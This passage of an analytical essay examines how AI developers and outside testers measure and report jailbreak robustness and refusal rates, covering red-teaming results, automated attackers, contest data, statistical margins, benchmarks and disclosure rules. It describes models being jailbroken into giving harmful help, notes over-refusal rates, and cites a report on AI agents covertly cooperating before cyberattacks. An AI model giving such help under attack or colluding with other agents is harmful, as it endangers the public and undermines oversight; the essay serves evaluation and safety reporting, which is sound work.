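Inside information doesn't guarantee success, though. Four private companies tested GPT-6 Astra with feedback on which safeguard had blocked them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get Astra to give help that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved. OpenAI's own automated searches, however, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added further protections against them. The experts' success against GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflects that system as well as their access.

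Access also matters less once someone has found a jailbreak, because other people can use it without the skill or information needed to find it. OpenAI can block a jailbreak when it learns of one, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. In *Security Stress Test*, which covers the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI warns that people with little skill can reuse a single fixed attack on many requests, and that nobody can patch copies of the model already in circulation.

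Some of the most worrying results came from attackers with no special access. FAR.AI attacked Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through the ordinary API, using techniques adapted largely from public sources. Franco's attacker was a program running on a freely available model, with no human expert involved. It got harmful help from Opus 4.8 on about one request in 12.

The weight the expert tests deserve depends on the harm. A few capable people attacking critical software could do great damage, and they might spend months on what took the institute's testers hours. For self-harm or a teenager's violent plans, the typical user has probably never heard of a universal jailbreak, so tests that imitate such users are more informative. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports on one such test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as teenagers,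 and eight of the 10 chatbots they tried helped them plan attacks. This result counts chatbots rather than replies, so it can't be compared with a refusal rate, but it is evidence that some products fail even when the user isn't an expert.

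## What a card would have to state for its figure to be usable

A developer could make its refusal rate far more useful by adding one paragraph about how it got the number. The paragraph would need to give:

1. The source and number of the test prompts, and the topics they cover.
2. The number of rewordings of each request, and the share of requests that got harmful help in at least one of them.
3. The number of attempts at each prompt, and whether a single harmful reply counts as a failure.
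4. The number of turns, and whether the attacker could react to the model's replies.
5. The version of the model, its reasoning setting and the date of the test.
6. The safeguards in use, such as a system prompt or classifiers.
7. The definition of harmful help, the grader, and how often the grader was wrong in each direction.
8. The result for the worst category, with the number of prompts in it.
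9. The over-refusal rate for the same version with the same safeguards.
10. A margin of error for each rate.

Some of these items take only a sentence. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a near-final version, so readers know the released model could differ slightly. The date matters because SecureBio has seen scores change from one day to the next.

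Developers should define harmful help before the test. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. A developer that decides afterwards can classify borderline replies in whatever way makes its results look best. The paper also recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's reply, because a harmless answer to a terrible request is a much smaller problem than a dangerous answer to it.

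### "Refuses 90%", written out in full

Suppose a card contains only the sentence "The model refuses 90% of harmful requests." With invented numbers, a full version could read:

> Outside specialists wrote 400 harmful requests, 50 in each of eight categories. On December 1, the release version of the model, at its default reasoning setting and without a system prompt or classifiers, refused 360 of them in their original wording (90% ± 3, a 95% confidence interval). It gave harmful help on 24 (6%) and harmless help on 16. In ten attempts at each of five wordings (the original and four rewordings), the model gave harmful help at least once on 100 requests (25% ± 4). An attacker program that could adapt over one conversation of up to 20 messages got harmful help on 80 (20% ± 4). With the classifiers on, these counts fell to 12 (3% ± 2) and 16 (4% ± 2). In the worst category, cybercrime, the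 model refused 35 of 50 requests in their original wording. The model also refused 12 of 400 harmless requests on the same subjects (3% ± 2), or 28 (7% ± 3) with the classifiers on. A language model graded the replies, and people checked every reply it flagged. In a separate check, the grader missed 12 of 300 harmful replies (4%).

The 90% is still there, but most readers would need one of the other numbers. A company planning to use the model without the developer's classifiers should look at the 25% and the 20%. The 3% and the 4% are more relevant to the public product. A scientist deciding whether to subscribe may care most about the 7%.

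The sentence about people checking flagged replies is essential. With 50 replies to each request, a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would raise the 25% to about 55% if nobody checked its flags.

The lowest of eight scores is partly low by chance, so the worst category calls for some caution. If the model's true refusal rate were 90% in every category, the lowest score would typically be about 84% with 50 prompts per category. A score of 70% is too low for chance alone to explain, so this model probably has a weakness in cybercrime.

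### Margins of error

For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* at 0.9 and *n* at 400, the margin is 2.9 percentage points, so the interval is 87% to 93%. If the developer repeated the test many times with new prompts of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The cybercrime score, based on 50 prompts, has a margin of about 13 points.

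The formula breaks down when a model passes every prompt. It then gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. The usual replacement is the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

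*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a test of n prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No failures in 300 prompts therefore still allows a true failure rate of about 1%. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, a tester would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

Both formulas assume that prompts are independent, but rewordings of one request are not. A model that refuses a request in one wording is more likely to refuse it in the next, so the second refusal adds less information than a refusal of a new request would. If a tester writes 10 versions each of 30 requests and the model refuses all 300, the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 1%. But if the versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent observations,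 and the true rate could be as high as 10%.

In Heverin's test of GPT-4.1, the ordinary formula, which treats each prompt as a separate observation, gives the 5.3% escape rate a margin of 1.1 points. But the escapes came from only 21 of the 66 requests, and treating each request as one observation makes the margin at least 1.9 points (the exact figure depends on how the escapes were spread over those 21). The easiest way to avoid understating the margin is to count requests instead of prompts, as the invented statement does with its 100 out of 400.

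Anthropic's current card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives margins for most of its rates, and the rule of three could supply the missing margins for scores of 0% and 100%. If the card's prompts in seven languages are translations of one another, margins that treat them as independent are too narrow. OpenAI gives intervals for GPT-6 Astra's static jailbreak test, but not for its biology requests or, in the August card, for the Production Benchmarks.

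### Gray Swan's tracker

Even a complete statement describes only one company's test. Kaiyom and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers' reporting was fairly standardised for capabilities but not for safety. Outside organisations have since begun to test many models with the same method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, reports the cost to break a model, and several other such tests report rates.

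Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 78 models on up to 17 tests. Two of the tests cover jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons, in single prompts and in longer conversations. For each of 54 models, Gray Swan reports the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. These are the figures for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
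|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The tracker's overview shows these rates without margins of error. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan would need about 140 attempts per model to show that Gemini 4 Neon is easier to break than GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, but about 1,700 per model to show a difference between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's 1.4% rate per attempt is compatible with anywhere from a 1.4% to a 13% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

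The attacks come from Gray Swan's public contests, which use anonymous models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new version of the platform offers $300,000 in prizes. In a contest from November 16 to 27, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on the tenth message has a success rate of 10%. A reader who mistook this rate for the share of conversations that succeed would underestimate the risk.

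The same contest shows how much success depends on the attacker. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every message had the same chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some people probably gave up early, but skill must also have varied widely. An average over all participants is therefore a poor estimate of what the best of them could do.

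Gray Swan keeps its test items private. It also sells evaluations to developers, offering findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Some of the companies in its table may therefore be its customers. That is a reason for other testers to repeat the results, though Gray Swan would also lose business if its ratings proved unreliable.

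### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, which is known for comparing models' abilities, introduced a different kind of table on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The table combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

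A single score can't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose, for illustration, that a score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 86, and so does a model that refuses 84% and answers 90%. The first would annoy its users by refusing 40% of harmless requests, and the second would fail to refuse 16 times as many harmful ones.

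One of the index's components is an adapted version of *FORTRESS* (2025), which pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and close to zero for over-refusal. Scale Labs, which maintains the FORTRESS leaderboard, publishes some of the prompts and keeps others private. It uses a panel of model graders with separate instructions for each prompt.

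Another component is an adapted version of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. In the small public sample described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a program sorts replies by searching for refusal phrases, which is a crude way to grade them. Artificial Analysis may grade its version differently, but the sample shows why a combined score needs a description of the grader for each part.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. It says this simulates how a motivated attacker would use each model. The choice is sensible, but a gap between an open and a closed model may come from the classifiers rather than the models' training.

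Open-weight models do badly elsewhere too. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they fared worst in Gray Swan's tracker. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI found that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two.

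The index deliberately covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. Its partners identified the harms that concerned them most, and two of these partners, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also develop models. Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale are among its supporters, so the outside tests are less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number.

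### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry-funded non-profit, tests the same systems with and without attacks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe rate on ordinary prompts − safe rate under attack

A system that responds safely to 90% of the ordinary prompts and 70% of the attacks has a gap of 20 percentage points. The benchmark uses the same grader for both rates, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the grader's errors. They don't cancel if the grader makes more errors on disguised requests than on plain ones. MLCommons (2026) later warned that a grader's overall accuracy can hide such weaknesses, and recommended checking graders separately on each kind of attack.

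MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 systems. Attacks lowered the grades of 29 systems by one level and six by two. The other four kept their grades, although MLCommons notes elsewhere that all 39 did worse under attack than in ordinary use. This is possible because each grade covers a wide range. A system is "Good" if between 7.7% and 23.1% of its responses are unsafe, so it could go from 8% to 23% and keep its grade, while another could lose a grade by going from 23% to 24%. The percentages would therefore be more useful than the grades.

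The benchmark has several other limits. Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models and didn't name them, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a product. The tests cover only single prompts in English. The prompts come from a practice set that developers can use while building their systems, so some models may have learned to refuse the ordinary versions, which would make the gap look larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions the good ratings of several frontier models just before the drop under attack, so readers could easily assume the drop was measured on the best closed models.

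Goel and colleagues planned a full version for early 2026. In February MLCommons instead published version 0.7, which classifies attacks and includes advice on testing, and said it was "not a Benchmark release." Version 0.5 is still the newest version with results. In version 0.7, MLCommons advises testers to write several variants for each kind of attack, document how they chose them, and run every test with and without the attack.

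Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the working group behind the benchmarks, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Their involvement makes developers more likely to accept the method, but it also gives these companies a say in how hard the test is.

Conley and Chang similarly propose that developers publish single-turn and multi-turn rates side by side, and review any model for which the two differ by more than 15 points. Under that rule, GPT-5.4, with a gap of 22 points, would need a review, and Claude Opus 4.5, with a gap of nine, would not. The gap should never replace the rates themselves, because a model that fails half the time under both conditions has a gap of zero.

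### What laws and commitments require

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and to justify them, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The code also calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. This comes closest of any of these rules to requiring tests with changed prompts, but the code doesn't specify how many rewordings or attempts to test. Companies send the full results to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

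California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't prescribe a metric, so a developer could comply without publishing a refusal rate, let alone one for reworded requests.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The developers don't have to publish any particular figure by then, but an auditor could ask for every item on the checklist. The deadline's effect will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of it becomes public. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government decided not to release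 its own framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders can't check whether the framework covers changed prompts.

Congress may go further than the EU code and the California law. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills under which a new Commerce Department regulator would set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI and could block dangerous models. Such a regulator could require developers to report their results in one format, which neither the code nor the law does.

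### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything. If a card gave the weakest category, the most effective way to disguise a request and the number of attempts it took to succeed, attackers would know where to start. The risk is greatest for biological weapons, because one successful attempt could matter more than thousands of failed ones.

But the checklist doesn't require a card to include the text of an attack. MLCommons publishes results without the attack text, and a developer could report a jailbreak's success rate after fixing the weakness. For the most dangerous subjects, it could give the breakdown by category only to auditors. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists evaluations before release among the main safeguards because they help developers decide how to release a model and how to protect it. GovAI's researchers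 have also studied embedded assessments, which give outsiders a closer view of a company's internal systems than a published card could. The public would still have to trust the assessors, but that is better than relying only on what the developer says.

Publishing a test also encourages developers to train for it. Keeping the prompts private only partly prevents this, because a company that knows its card will include a score for past-tense rewordings can write its own and train on them. Private prompts also make the result harder for outsiders to check. Scale Labs' mixture of public and private prompts is a reasonable compromise, because a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them before. Changing the kinds of rewording each year would also help, but it would make progress harder to track.

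Detailed figures could make different tests look more comparable than they are. Two cards might both report "25% after 50 attempts" but use different requests and graders. Developers with demanding tests would also look worse than those with easy ones, which gives every developer a reason to choose an easy test.

This seems a better argument for common tests than for short cards. Readers compare refusal rates anyway, and if two cards give only 90% and 95%, readers can't tell that the comparison is unfair. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a standard for part of the problem. It is a shared severity scale, similar to the one that security researchers use for software flaws, and it rates a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.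 With it, two companies could compare the worst jailbreak that each had found, even if their refusal rates came from different prompts. The scale doesn't measure how hard either company looked, so readers would still need the number of attempts and a description of the attackers.
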